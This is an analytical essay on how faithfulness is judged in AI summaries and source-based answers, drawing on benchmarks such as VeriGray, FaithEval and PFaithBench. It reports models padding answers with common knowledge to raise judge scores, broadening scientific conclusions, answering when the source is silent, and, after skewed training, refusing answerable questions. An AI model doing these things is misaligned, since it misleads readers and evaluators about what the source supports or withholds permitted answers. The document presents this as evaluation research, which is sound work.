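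This causes trouble for a tolerant standard, one that accepts s whenever D ∪ E ⊨ s. If E already entails s, then D ∪ E also entails s, whatever D is, because in ordinary logic adding premises to a valid deduction cannot make it invalid. The claim about antibiotics would therefore follow just as well from an unrelated letter. When every source "supports" a claim in this way, the standard tests only whether the claim is true and gives no information about how the output relates to its source.

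A tolerant standard therefore needs a relevance condition, which makes sure that the source contributes something. The simplest version requires that background knowledge alone does not entail the claim:

> D ∪ E ⊨ s and E ⊭ s

Output B, "He had a fever on Monday", passes. Medical knowledge includes the threshold for a fever but not Mr Ortiz's temperature. Output C correctly fails.

However, if E includes every known fact, this version also rejects the golf example. Nicklaus's six Masters victories are in any encyclopaedia, so E entails the claim without the article. This version would also reject many plain inferences about famous people but accept similar ones about Mr Ortiz, because nobody has written an encyclopaedia entry about him.

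A better version asks whether there is at least one way to reach the claim that needs the source. It accepts s if some part of the background knowledge, E′, meets both of these conditions:

> D ∪ E′ ⊨ s and E′ ⊭ s

For the golf claim, E′ can be the single fact that each Masters victory earns a green jacket. That fact is not specific to Nicklaus, so the claim still depends on the article. No such E′ exists for the claim about antibiotics, provided that E′ contains only facts a person could know without already knowing s. This condition is needed because, under material implication, an "if" sentence is true whenever its second half is true. "If Mr Ortiz's temperature was 39.4 °C, antibiotics do not act on viruses" would then be true, and together with the letter it would yield output C. But a person would have no reason to believe that sentence unless they already knew that antibiotics do not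 act on viruses.

The condition also has to apply to single claims instead of whole sentences. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, made test cases by adding descriptions to names in correct summaries. In one, a woman charged with murder is in custody at a hospital "in Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom". The sentence as a whole passes because the woman's custody comes from the source, not from background knowledge. Checking the two claims separately shows that the claim that Belfast is a city of the United Kingdom doesn't come from the article.

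### Trying the condition on other cases

Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, gives two more examples of output that adds to its source. In the first, a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and the system answers that it is in Paris after retrieving a passage that gives the tower's height and completion date but not its location. In the second, from RAGTruth, a dataset of labelled model outputs, a model writes that a restaurant accepts credit cards, although the business's data don't mention this. RAGTruth counts such statements as hallucinations but gives them a separate tag, "implicit_true".

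| Claim | From the source | From background knowledge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Ortiz had a fever on Monday. | 39.4 °C on Monday | A fever starts at about 38 °C. | Passes |
| Nicklaus won the Masters six times. | Six green jackets | Masters winners get a green jacket. | Passes |
| The shortlist is for the 2014 Booker Prize. | The prize is in its 46th year. | The 46th year was 2014. | Passes |
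| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Nothing | The whole claim | Fails |
| Antibiotics do not act on viruses. | Nothing | The whole claim | Fails |
| The restaurant accepts credit cards. | It is a restaurant. | Most restaurants accept cards. | Fails |

The restaurant claim fails for a different reason from the two above it. The source gives the claim some support but makes it only probable, so it fails the tolerant standard even when that standard has no relevance condition. A tag such as "implicit_true" is misleading if it covers both facts that anyone can look up and reasonable guesses about one business.

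A harder case in VeriGray concerns a chemical plant. The article mentions an explosion there in July 2013, and a summary calls it the plant's "last one". The reader has to know from elsewhere that no other explosion followed. The claim passes, but this outside fact is as specific to the plant as the claim itself and much harder to check than the colour of a golfer's jacket. A claim that passes this condition may still depend on outside facts that few readers could confirm.

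The condition can also seem too strict. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without linking the two, and a journalist who writes "President Obama". The word "President" adds a small claim that doesn't depend on the article, so it fails the condition as the claim about antibiotics does, yet few readers would object. The same is true of calling Belfast a city of the United Kingdom.

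The annotation guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) suggest another way to decide which additions to allow. Annotators first check each claim against the source, and may use outside references for "widely accepted general knowledge that the source presupposes". An article about Obama's presidency arguably presupposes that Obama is president, and one about the Eiffel Tower that it is in Paris. The doctor's letter doesn't presuppose anything about viruses. This rule matches most people's reactions more closely, but annotators have to decide what a text presupposes, which is harder than pointing to the words it contains. The guidelines' scoring scale also omits the restriction. It gives full marks if every claim is supported by the source or verifiable elsewhere, so an annotator who followed it to the letter would accept the remark about antibiotics.

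Other instructions from 2026, written for judge models (language models that label other models' outputs), differ even more. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells the judge to reject a sentence if it introduces information not in the source, or if the judge is in doubt. *WinSyn* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions from a company's documents, tells the judge to mark common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported.

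The *WinSyn* rule has no relevance condition, so adding common knowledge can raise an answer's score. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total, with half a point for partial support. An answer with two supported claims and two invented ones scores 0.5. If the model adds four sentences of common knowledge, six of the eight claims count as supported and the score rises to 0.75, although the two inventions remain and the answer draws no more on the company's documents than before.

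### Judges that already know the answer

A judge model has to detect when a fact is missing from the source, which is difficult if the fact is already part of the model's own knowledge. Ding and colleagues gave several models the class definitions and asked them to label the sentences in VeriGray. The models missed most of the Out-Dependent sentences, usually labeling them faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models may inadvertently draw on their own knowledge.

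Ding and colleagues also let GPT-5 search the web pages that the annotators had cited. It was then right more often when it labelled a sentence Out-Dependent, but it did not find a larger share of the Out-Dependent sentences. It scored much better when they excluded sentences that were Out-Dependent, ambiguous or without facts, and grouped its labels for the rest into faithful and unfaithful. Its accuracy, averaged over those two groups, was then 83.6%.

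Qi and colleagues tested free-standing additions with a dataset of 1,336 summaries. About a third contain a true description, such as the one of Belfast, a third contain a false one ("a city in America"), and a third contain no addition. The judge had to tell the three apart. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.46, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms against the judge. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives 0.32. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it more likely to overlook true additions.

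To find out why, Qi and colleagues read 30 of GPT-4o's errors. In 63.3% of them, the judge found no hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added information was faithful. Giving the judge retrieved evidence from the article and from a store of background facts corrected about half of these errors. Using a larger model did not reliably help, since one with 72 billion parameters did no better overall than one with 32 billion.

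GPT-4o is old, and newer judges do better on related tasks. In September 2026, Perez used Claude Fable 5.1 to label claims about city neighbourhoods by both origin and correctness. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 85.0% of a sample of 2,203 claims. But the largest group of disagreements was again about which claims still count as inferences from the supplied figures.

If a judge misses true additions, a strict standard becomes tolerant in practice. A developer may instruct the judge to reject everything that isn't in the source, get a high score, and conclude that the model adds nothing. But the model may be adding many facts that the judge doesn't flag because it knows them too.

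### Useful to whom?

The strongest argument for additions is that readers often want them. The user who asked where the Eiffel Tower is would gain nothing from being told that the passage doesn't mention its location. A patient reading a copy of their doctor's letter may not know that 39.4 °C is a fever, and may also want a sentence explaining what antibiotics do.

Some tools stick so strictly to the source that they fail to make obvious inferences. Tay gave NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a user's own documents, a statement that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1 January 1959, then asked whether Lee was born after 2 January 1959. NotebookLM failed to answer no, while GPT-4o got it right. The answer requires only the outside knowledge that people are born before they take office, and a rule against using such knowledge would rule out most ordinary reading.

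But Tay had tried NotebookLM because it avoided a mistake that many other tools made. Given the abstract of a study of gender bias in literature search, those tools answered that one search method would find more papers co-authored by men. The study had counted gender-related concepts in the papers and had not looked at the authors' gender. Like the inference about green jackets, this one starts from the source, but the assumption linking the source to the conclusion is false. Connecting knowledge therefore needs checking too, and an error in it can be harder to spot than a free-standing addition because the result looks like a finding of the study.

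Readers who see only the output cannot do this checking. In a summary of the doctor's letter, the added sentence about antibiotics looks the same as the sentences that come from the letter. The added sentence is true, but the summary may lead a patient to believe, wrongly, that the doctor wrote it.

Tay notes that people who search academic literature generally prefer answers that stick to the sources, because they can check each statement against a citation. One user of the research tool Undermind found that it had accurately reported an incorrect abstract, but didn't mind because the mistake was traceable. A correct statement of unknown origin would have been less useful to someone writing a literature review.

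Many other readers never open the source. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. A citation next to an added claim probably makes people who stop at the overview trust the claim more, without leading them to check it.

Connecting knowledge is easier to defend than free-standing additions because it is part of understanding a text, and a reader who doubts the result can return to the passage it started from. A free-standing addition has no such passage.

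### Labelling what was added

A model could also include additions but mark them. A summary of the doctor's letter might read:

> His temperature was 39.4 °C on Monday, which is a fever. Dr Lee thinks the new antibiotic may be helping, but most of his symptoms remain. The doctor would not discharge him before Thursday's blood test. [Background, not from the letter: antibiotics do not act on viruses.]

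The summary treats the two kinds of outside knowledge differently. It keeps the figure of 39.4 °C next to the word "fever", so a reader can check the inference without a label. The free-standing addition gets a note, so nobody will attribute it to the doctor. The note is a little clumsy to read, and a summary with ten of them would be worse than one without the additions. Having to label additions may be a useful limit, since any that don't merit a label can probably be left out.

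Instructions to a model could follow the example of Perez's test. Perez's prompt instructs the model to treat the supplied figures as its source of truth, to use general knowledge only for what they don't cover, and never to contradict them. Perez labels each claim by origin afterwards, so a true addition counts neither as a failure nor as evidence that the model read the figures correctly. If the model also had to label the claims in its answer, the reader would get the same information.

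But the labels have to be right, and the model that writes them may have the same difficulty as the judges. If it leaves a fact from memory unlabeled, the fact will appear to come from the source, and the reader will trust it more because the other additions are labeled. Citations have a similar weakness. Google designed AI Overviews so that readers could trace claims to the linked pages, but for 7.0% of the claims, Xu and colleagues found nothing relevant on the cited pages they could read.

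Labelled additions also need to be checked for truth, and a test of faithfulness may not check them. Some models in VeriGray added notes about their own summaries. One, for example, explained that it had left out Mo Farah's 2016 gold medal as irrelevant. Ding and colleagues excluded these notes from scoring because they are not part of the summary. If a test treated background notes the same way, a model could put an invented fact in a note without losing points.

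## Can every sentence be supported and the source still be misrepresented?

A summary can mislead without adding anything. Output D, which contains only Dr Lee's hopeful remark about the antibiotic, passes the entailment and no-addition standards but fails the intent standard. A distinction from the philosophy of language helps explain why.

### What is said and what is meant

In lectures he gave in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice separated what a speaker says from what the speaker means by saying it. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by says only where the garage is, but also means that it is probably open and has petrol to sell, since otherwise there would be no point in mentioning it. Grice argued that people in a conversation normally cooperate by trying to be truthful, relevant and clear,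 and to give as much information as the situation requires. Listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker has left unstated.

People read summaries in much the same way. They assume that a summary keeps the most important points, so they infer that nothing more important is missing. Everything output D states is in the letter, but it falsely implies that Dr Lee's hopeful guess is the main news. An entailment check would not detect this, because it covers only what is stated.

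The letter also conveys things it doesn't state. Its full sentence is "Dr Lee thinks the new antibiotic may be helping, but most of his symptoms remain". A model could reverse the clauses and write "Most of his symptoms remain, but Dr Lee thinks the new antibiotic may be helping." The second version sounds like good news because English speakers tend to put the more important point after "but". Yet on Grice's account, the contrast that "but" suggests is not part of what the sentence states, so both versions are true in exactly the same circumstances.

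### Summaries made of copied sentences

A summary can misrepresent its source even when all its text is copied from that source, though many researchers used to assume otherwise. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles from 16 systems that only copied sentences or parts of sentences. Two annotators checked each summary for five problems, and 30.3% of the summaries had at least one. Most of the examples below come from an article about an Indian army team that planned to collect rubbish on Mount Everest.

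| Problem | Share of summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A word points to the wrong thing | 3.9% | "That's why" the team will climb now follows a sentence about most climbers failing to reach the top. |
| A word points to nothing clear | 15.4% | The summary opens with "That's why". |
| Two parts join up wrongly | 1.1% | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs on into "to clean up the trash". |
| A connecting part is missing | 10.7% | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash". |
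| Misleading in some other way | 4.9% | In another article, readers may think that football players and wrestlers won a steak-eating contest. |

Only the problems in the first and third rows create a claim that doesn't follow from the article, and they affect at most 81 of the 484 flawed summaries. The rest, at least 403, have only problems that Zhang and colleagues consider compatible with entailment. Many of these are merely confusing. For example, a summary that opens with "But" is obviously missing something, and Rashkin and colleagues' procedure would probably reject it as not understandable.

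The summaries in the last row are more worrying because they read normally. People also disagree about them more. At least one annotator called 149 summaries misleading, but both did so for only 79, even after each had rechecked the cases only the other had marked. The 4.9% figure includes only those 79. The five existing automatic measures in the study correlated very weakly, at best, with these labels.

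Quotation marks can make the problem worse, because readers take them as a guarantee of accuracy. Suppose the doctor's letter says the new antibiotic "may be helping", and a summary reports that Dr Lee finds it to be "helping". The quoted word is in the letter, but the summary has dropped the doctor's uncertainty.

### Lost doubt and lost limits

The missing "may" in output E, "The antibiotic is helping", is easy to spot. Other qualifications disappear less visibly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for them in 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

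- It described a whole category without giving a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported the result in the present tense, as though it held in general and not just for the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

In one abstract, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and the conclusion that the model was summarising did not mention safety.

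Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts, compared with 46 of DeepSeek's summaries of those abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. When the prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, DeepSeek's count rose to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. These models are now well over a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the result is a good reason to test an instruction to "be accurate" before relying on it.

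It is possible to summarise a source without broadening its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

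Not every case in the count would mislead a reader. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would have drawn that conclusion from the abstract anyway. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad conclusions are sometimes justified, and measured only whether the summary went further than the text. The harm also depends on who reads the summary. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unqualified generalisations differently, so a chatbot may produce a summary that the scientists who did the research would find too broad.

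Output F, "Keep him in hospital at least until Thursday's blood test", turns a statement into an instruction, which is one of the three changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. It still passes the intent standard, because the doctor who writes "I would not discharge him" presumably wants the staff to keep the patient in. Researchers, by contrast, may avoid a recommendation because their evidence is too weak for one. But if the letter came from a specialist giving a second opinion to the doctor in charge, F would turn advice into an order. The ward staff would know whether the writer was in charge, but an annotator who had only the letter might not.

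### Who is speaking, and do they mean it?

Output E also drops Dr Lee's name, and software that writes up medical consultations can make a similar change. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial products. Two of them recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone calls, because the software had rewritten the patient's account as the doctor's findings. A strict checker could catch this, since nobody can physically examine a patient by telephone, but each finding might well match something the patient said, even though the note attributes it to the doctor.

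Irony is harder to catch because the source's words seem to support the literal reading. The closest evidence comes from fiction. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine experienced writers to rate summaries of their own short stories, 25 stories in all, on a four-point scale. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 wrote the summaries. None of the stories had appeared online, so the models could not have learned about them from reviews.

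Ten of the stories had an unreliable narrator, whom the reader is not supposed to believe. One claims to want a "small, normal life", then meets a woman who loves travelling and decides that she is "just like me". GPT-4 reported that the two share a desire for a simple life. The story gives no evidence that she wants one, and readers have reason to doubt that the narrator does. GPT-4's statement would be true if the narrator were right about both of them. All three models scored lower on stories with unreliable narrators. The sample was small, though, and so was the gap for GPT-4, which scored 3.28 on these stories and 3.45 on the others.

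The writers gave full marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. One writer said that a summary by Claude had represented all the "text" accurately but had missed or misread the "subtext". Subbiah and colleagues also had the models rate the summaries. Claude gave full marks for faithfulness to 85% of them, while the writers did so for only 27%. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may read fiction better.

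### Calmer than the original

A summary can also keep the facts and change the tone. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had the summarising tools built into the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet each summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. A model labelled each sentence of the summaries, and its labels agreed with human labels 94% of the time in a sample. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. Many of the rest contained background information that tended to be correct.

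The summaries were also much calmer than the articles. 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger received less angry summaries, while only 2.3% of the articles without anger received angry ones. About 31% of articles with a left-wing or right-wing slant received less slanted summaries.

Among the browsers, Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, but it also changed the articles' tone and slant most often. It toned down 73% of the angry articles and 53% of the right-leaning ones, compared with 34% of the left-leaning ones.

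Many readers would welcome calmer summaries. Xia and colleagues point out that partisan news feeds hostility between parties and that negative news drives people away from politics. But they also note that readers can tell from an outlet's tone how urgent it considers an event and where its sympathies lie, and that the summaries therefore reflect journalists' intent less well. Losing some anger may be harmless when the source is a news report, but if an opinion column argues that a decision was outrageous, a calm list of the facts leaves out its main claim. The audit compared summaries only with their articles, so it's unclear whether a human editor would have kept more of the anger.

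The problem predates these browsers. *P^3SUM* (2023) presents a summariser designed to preserve an article's political stance by using a political bias classifier to guide the text as it is generated. It preserved the stance better than much larger models in most of the tests. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the framing of about 15% of their sources, and the direction of the change varied. Summaries of product reviews most often went from positive to neutral, but summaries of news interviews became more negative almost as often as they became less negative.

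Slant is difficult to measure, so a low score may not mean that a summary has lost its source's slant. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models for faithful summaries of 1,000 articles already labelled left, centre or right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries, and its labels matched the articles' own in only about 38% to 44% of cases, where guessing would give 33%. But when the nine models labelled full articles, none of them, including Gemini 3 Pro, matched the existing labels more than 48% of the time. Most of the mismatch may therefore come from the labelling and not from the summaries.

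### A second test: coverage

Part of the intent standard can be made formal. A coverage test reverses the entailment standard and checks whether the source's main claims follow from the output. Write O for the whole output, D for the source as before, and K for the set of the source's main claims, each of them called k:

> Entailment: D ⊨ s, for every claim s in O
>
> Coverage: O ⊨ k, for every main claim k in K

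Suppose the doctor's letter has three main claims: Dr Lee thinks the antibiotic may be helping, most of the symptoms remain, and the doctor would not discharge Mr Ortiz before Thursday's test. Output D gets full marks for entailment but covers only one of these claims. An empty summary also passes the entailment standard, though it covers none of them.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, use both tests in a benchmark called MSumBench. They score faithfulness as the share of a summary's sentences that are free of factual errors, and completeness as the share of the source's key facts that can be inferred from the summary:

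> Completeness = (number of key facts that follow from the summary) ÷ (number of key facts in the source)

A copy of the whole source would score well on both faithfulness and completeness, so the evaluation also measures conciseness, the share of sentences that carry at least one key fact. In English, three leading commercial models of the time averaged 87.2% for faithfulness but only 52.5% for completeness. The documents had about 18 key facts each and the English summaries averaged about 90 words, so most summaries had to leave something out, and the completeness score doesn't mean that half of them were misleading.

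In the same benchmark, a model gives annotators a provisional verdict on whether each sentence is faithful. The model is told that a sentence is still consistent if it omits "one, some or all" of the specific details in the source. This rule makes sense for Min and colleagues because they measure omissions separately. But output D would pass under it, so someone who quoted only the faithfulness score could not tell from it that the symptoms and the advice were missing.

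### Which claims matter?

The result of a coverage test depends on who chooses the main claims. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system that looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, makes this choice in a separate step. It uses past summaries by clinicians to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include the content of each sentence in the record, then checks whether the new summary contains that content. Because it relies on what clinicians usually include rather than what the record's author intended, it should work well for routine facts but could miss an unusual remark that the author particularly wanted the next doctor to see.

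Judgements of importance are unstable without written rules. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade how much details of medical consultations mattered. The models' agreement was only 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written grading guide, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details.

Omissions are hard to find, even when everyone agrees that the missing fact matters, because the summary has no sentence to check. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one deliberate error, and had judge models score them. Across eight judge setups, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Judges did better when they had to list the facts in the conversation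 first and then look for each one in the note. The better of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, try to detect an omission without asking a model for a verdict. They pick one fact in the source and change it, for example from "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds". They leave the summary as it is. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is given each version of the source:

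> Δ = ℓ(O | D) − ℓ(O | D′)

D′ is the altered source, and ℓ is the average log probability of each word or word fragment in the summary. If the summary mentions the figure of three quarters, changing it to two thirds in the source should make the summary less probable, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits the figure, the change should make little difference.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with the fact and one without. Given a random summary of each kind, the method ranked the one with the omission as more suspicious 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best alternative they tried, which compared the summary directly with the fact, did so 64% of the time. However, paraphrasing the fact also shifted the probabilities, and when they corrected for that, the method's figure fell to between 59% and 62%. Much of the signal therefore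 came from shared wording rather than shared meaning. The method also needs someone to choose which fact to check.

### Entailment in both directions

A paraphrase should leave nothing out, so it can face a stricter test than a summary:

> D ⊨ O and O ⊨ D

Together, these conditions require the two texts to have the same content. Weakened claims such as output A fail, because 39.4 °C implies "above 39 °C" but not vice versa. A summary will normally fail the second condition, since it's supposed to omit things.

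Even this test doesn't capture intent. "Most of his symptoms remain, but Dr Lee thinks the new antibiotic may be helping" passes in both directions but changes the letter's emphasis. Output F meets the intent standard but would fail as a paraphrase of the letter's last sentence, because an instruction and an opinion do not strictly entail each other. A checker applying the intent standard still has to judge what a reader would take away.

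### Can anyone know what the author meant?

An obvious difficulty with the intent standard is that a reader may not care about the author's emphasis. A pharmacist may only want to know what Dr Lee thinks of the antibiotic, and output D answers that question well. D was misleading because it was presented as a summary of the letter, so its reader would assume that it contained the main points. The heading "Dr Lee's view of the antibiotic" would avoid that impression. A browser could likewise offer "the facts without the tone" and tell its users that this is what they are getting.

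Some authors want to deceive. A fraudster may send an email threatening to close the reader's bank account unless they enter a password, and it would be absurd if a summary had to help the fraud to be faithful. Grice's theory avoids this result because it holds that to mean something is to intend the audience to recognise the intention. The fraudster needs the plan to steal the money to stay hidden, so the plan is not part of what the email means. A faithful summary reports the demand and the threat, and its reader can understand the email without believing it. A writer who uses an unreliable narrator does want readers to see through the deception, so the narrator's unreliability is part of the story's meaning. Grice's theory helps less with a press release that contains only true statements but leaves out a company's losses, because a summary that preserves its emphasis will mislead people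 in the same way.

Authors are not perfect judges of their own texts either. One of the writers in the short-story study praised a summary for analysis that "even I—the writer—hadn't done". If faithfulness meant matching what was in the writer's mind, that analysis would count as an error. Conversely, if a doctor means Friday but writes "Thursday" in a letter, a summary with "Friday" would be unfaithful to the letter even if it matched the doctor's plan.

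Both cases suggest that a checker should look for an author's intent in the text. Zaenen and colleagues ask what a writer commits to by writing a given sentence, and other people can check the answer because a hedge, a "but", a name in front of an opinion and a limit of 26 weeks are all on the page. Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the wording of the conclusions without asking the researchers what they meant. Even in fiction, the evidence is often on the page. In one of the stories, the narrator remarks that a man called Arkady "looked nice" and then feels "warm in the cheeks". Claude misread whom the narrator was attracted to, but a reader could have corrected the mistake from those two phrases.

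The reply fails where the text doesn't settle what its author is committed to, as can happen with hedges. Fox and colleagues found that clinician-written notes had turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. The doctor may have been unsure, or may have been certain and said "I think" to sound gentle, and the transcript alone can't show which. In another of the short stories, "The cold settled into me" was meant to tell readers that the narrator died at the summit. A summary stated that the narrator decided to stay there, and the writer marked this as an error. Many readers of the story might have missed the death too, but a summary that kept the writer's phrase would have given its readers a chance to notice it.

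## What should the model do when the source is wrong, silent or contradictory?

Suppose the doctor's letter gives Mr Ortiz's temperature on Monday as 93.4 °C, which no living person could have. A model summarising the letter can repeat the figure, change it to 39.4 °C without comment, or report the figure and add that it can't be right.

The silent change could be wrong. People often swap two digits, but the doctor may have got the unit wrong instead. A reading of 93.4 °F is about 34 °C, so the summary would report a fever in a patient who was dangerously cold, and its readers would have no reason to check. Repeating the figure at least lets readers see the mistake, but only because this one is absurd. If the letter gave the wrong day for the blood test, repeating it would pass the error on.

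### When the source is wrong

Putting "according to the letter" before the figure makes the third option possible because it lets the model report the claim without endorsing it. The correction goes in a separate sentence, which the reader can recognise as the model's own. A strict no-addition standard would still count that sentence as an addition, and some jobs don't allow additions. A court interpreter, for example, has to keep a speaker's errors in the translation.

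Lawyers face a similar problem when a court overrules a case they want to cite. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model built by the information company Thomson Reuters, describes a test with 401 such cases. The user asks the model to draft a passage that relies on the overruled case. To pass, the model has to recognise the problem and either decline or write text explaining why the lawyer can't use the case. An accurate account of the old ruling isn't enough, because the ruling is no longer law.

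Attribution is harder when the user wants a bare answer. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models available by September 2024. One of its tests has 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with an invented article that supports a wrong answer. In one example, the article claims that wood is magnetic, the question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the expected answer is "Wood is magnetic". Without the articles, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With them, it gave the article's answer 47.5% of the time, although people could find that answer about 95% of the time.

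Ming and colleagues treat the gap as a failure of faithfulness, since they prompted models to use only the information provided. On that view, "according to the article" is implied in every answer. But if someone copies "Wood is magnetic" into revision notes, the notes won't include that qualification. The score also doesn't show whether a model missed the article's answer because it relied on correct information from its training or because it misread the article.

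More recent models show a similar gap. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked models 791 questions twice, once with a true source and once with a version edited to contradict the facts. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download, gave the source's answer 85.5% of the time when the source was true and 42.1% when it was false.

A document that contradicts a model's training data may be false, but it may also be newer, so models shouldn't simply rely more on their memory. Perez supplies models with current local data for this reason, and notes that this helps only if the model doesn't override the data with what it remembers. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, report that making models more factually accurate can make them less faithful to their context. A developer who rewards only true answers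 may therefore get a model that more often corrects the source without saying so, sometimes wrongly.

### When the source is silent

The letter gives no temperature for Tuesday. If a user asks for it, a model that answers only from the letter should abstain, meaning decline to answer because the source lacks the information.

Abstaining is hardest when the source seems to contain the answer. In one item from FaithEval, a passage gives the share of Dallas commuters who drove alone in 2009, and the shares who carpooled or took public transport in 2015. The question asks whether more commuters carpooled or took public transport in 2009. The correct response is "unknown", although carpooling is a reasonable guess because it was far ahead in 2015. One model, Phi-3-medium, answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with the original passages, but abstained on only 7.4% when the passages lacked the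 answer.

A test made up entirely of unanswerable questions has an obvious flaw: a model that always replied "unknown" would get full marks. Zhang and colleagues therefore built PFaithBench, released in October 2026, from pairs. Each question comes with a source D⁺ that contains the answer and a source D⁻ that lacks it. To make D⁻, they replaced a necessary passage with an irrelevant one, or had a model rewrite the text to remove the key information and two postgraduates check the result. The prompt tells models to use only the source and to write "I don't know" if it isn't sufficient. Three of the measures are:

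> Over-answering = P(the model answers, with D⁻)
>
> Over-abstention = P("I don't know", with D⁺)
>
> Strict accuracy = P(correct answer with D⁺, and "I don't know" with D⁻)

The benchmark has 3,344 pairs. The 39 models come from seven families, and 12 are repeat runs with the model's built-in reasoning mode switched on. Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 over-answered substantially more than they over-abstained.

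| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B answered 81.4% of questions correctly when the source contained the answer, the highest rate of all 39 models. A test with only such questions would have ranked it first, but it handled both halves of a pair correctly only about a third of the time. Reasoning increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 models tested with and without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that over-answering may come from training that rewards correct answers and treats even a justified "I don't know" as a mistake. All of the models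 have freely available weights, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the source didn't contain it, and in most model families the larger models did this more often. A user who just wants the fact might be pleased, but can't tell whether the model remembered the answer or guessed it.

"The source doesn't say" is a better reply than "I don't know", because it is true whether or not the model remembers the answer. The model can then offer what it remembers, labelled as such, and say what the source does contain. For Tuesday's temperature, a good reply would be that the letter gives only Monday's, which was 39.4 °C. Chen and colleagues use a similar idea in a test of 144 legal queries with missing facts. In one, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the query leaves out who owned it and which state's law applies. A model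 gets credit if it names the missing fact, asks about it, or makes its answer depend on it.

### Training a model to abstain

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on pairs like those in the benchmark. With D⁻, the model earned +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. With D⁺, it earned +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. After this training, strict accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on questions that require combining several passages, and from 39.5% to 75.3% on questions that require only one.

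The pairing was essential. In another run, all the answerable training questions needed several passages, and all the unanswerable ones needed only one. The same model then answered 63.4% of the unanswerable several-passage questions and refused 61.7% of the answerable single-passage ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking whether the source contained the answer. An even split of answerable and unanswerable questions worked best. Training only on unanswerable questions reduced strict accuracy to zero, and training only on answerable ones made both Llama models answer everything.

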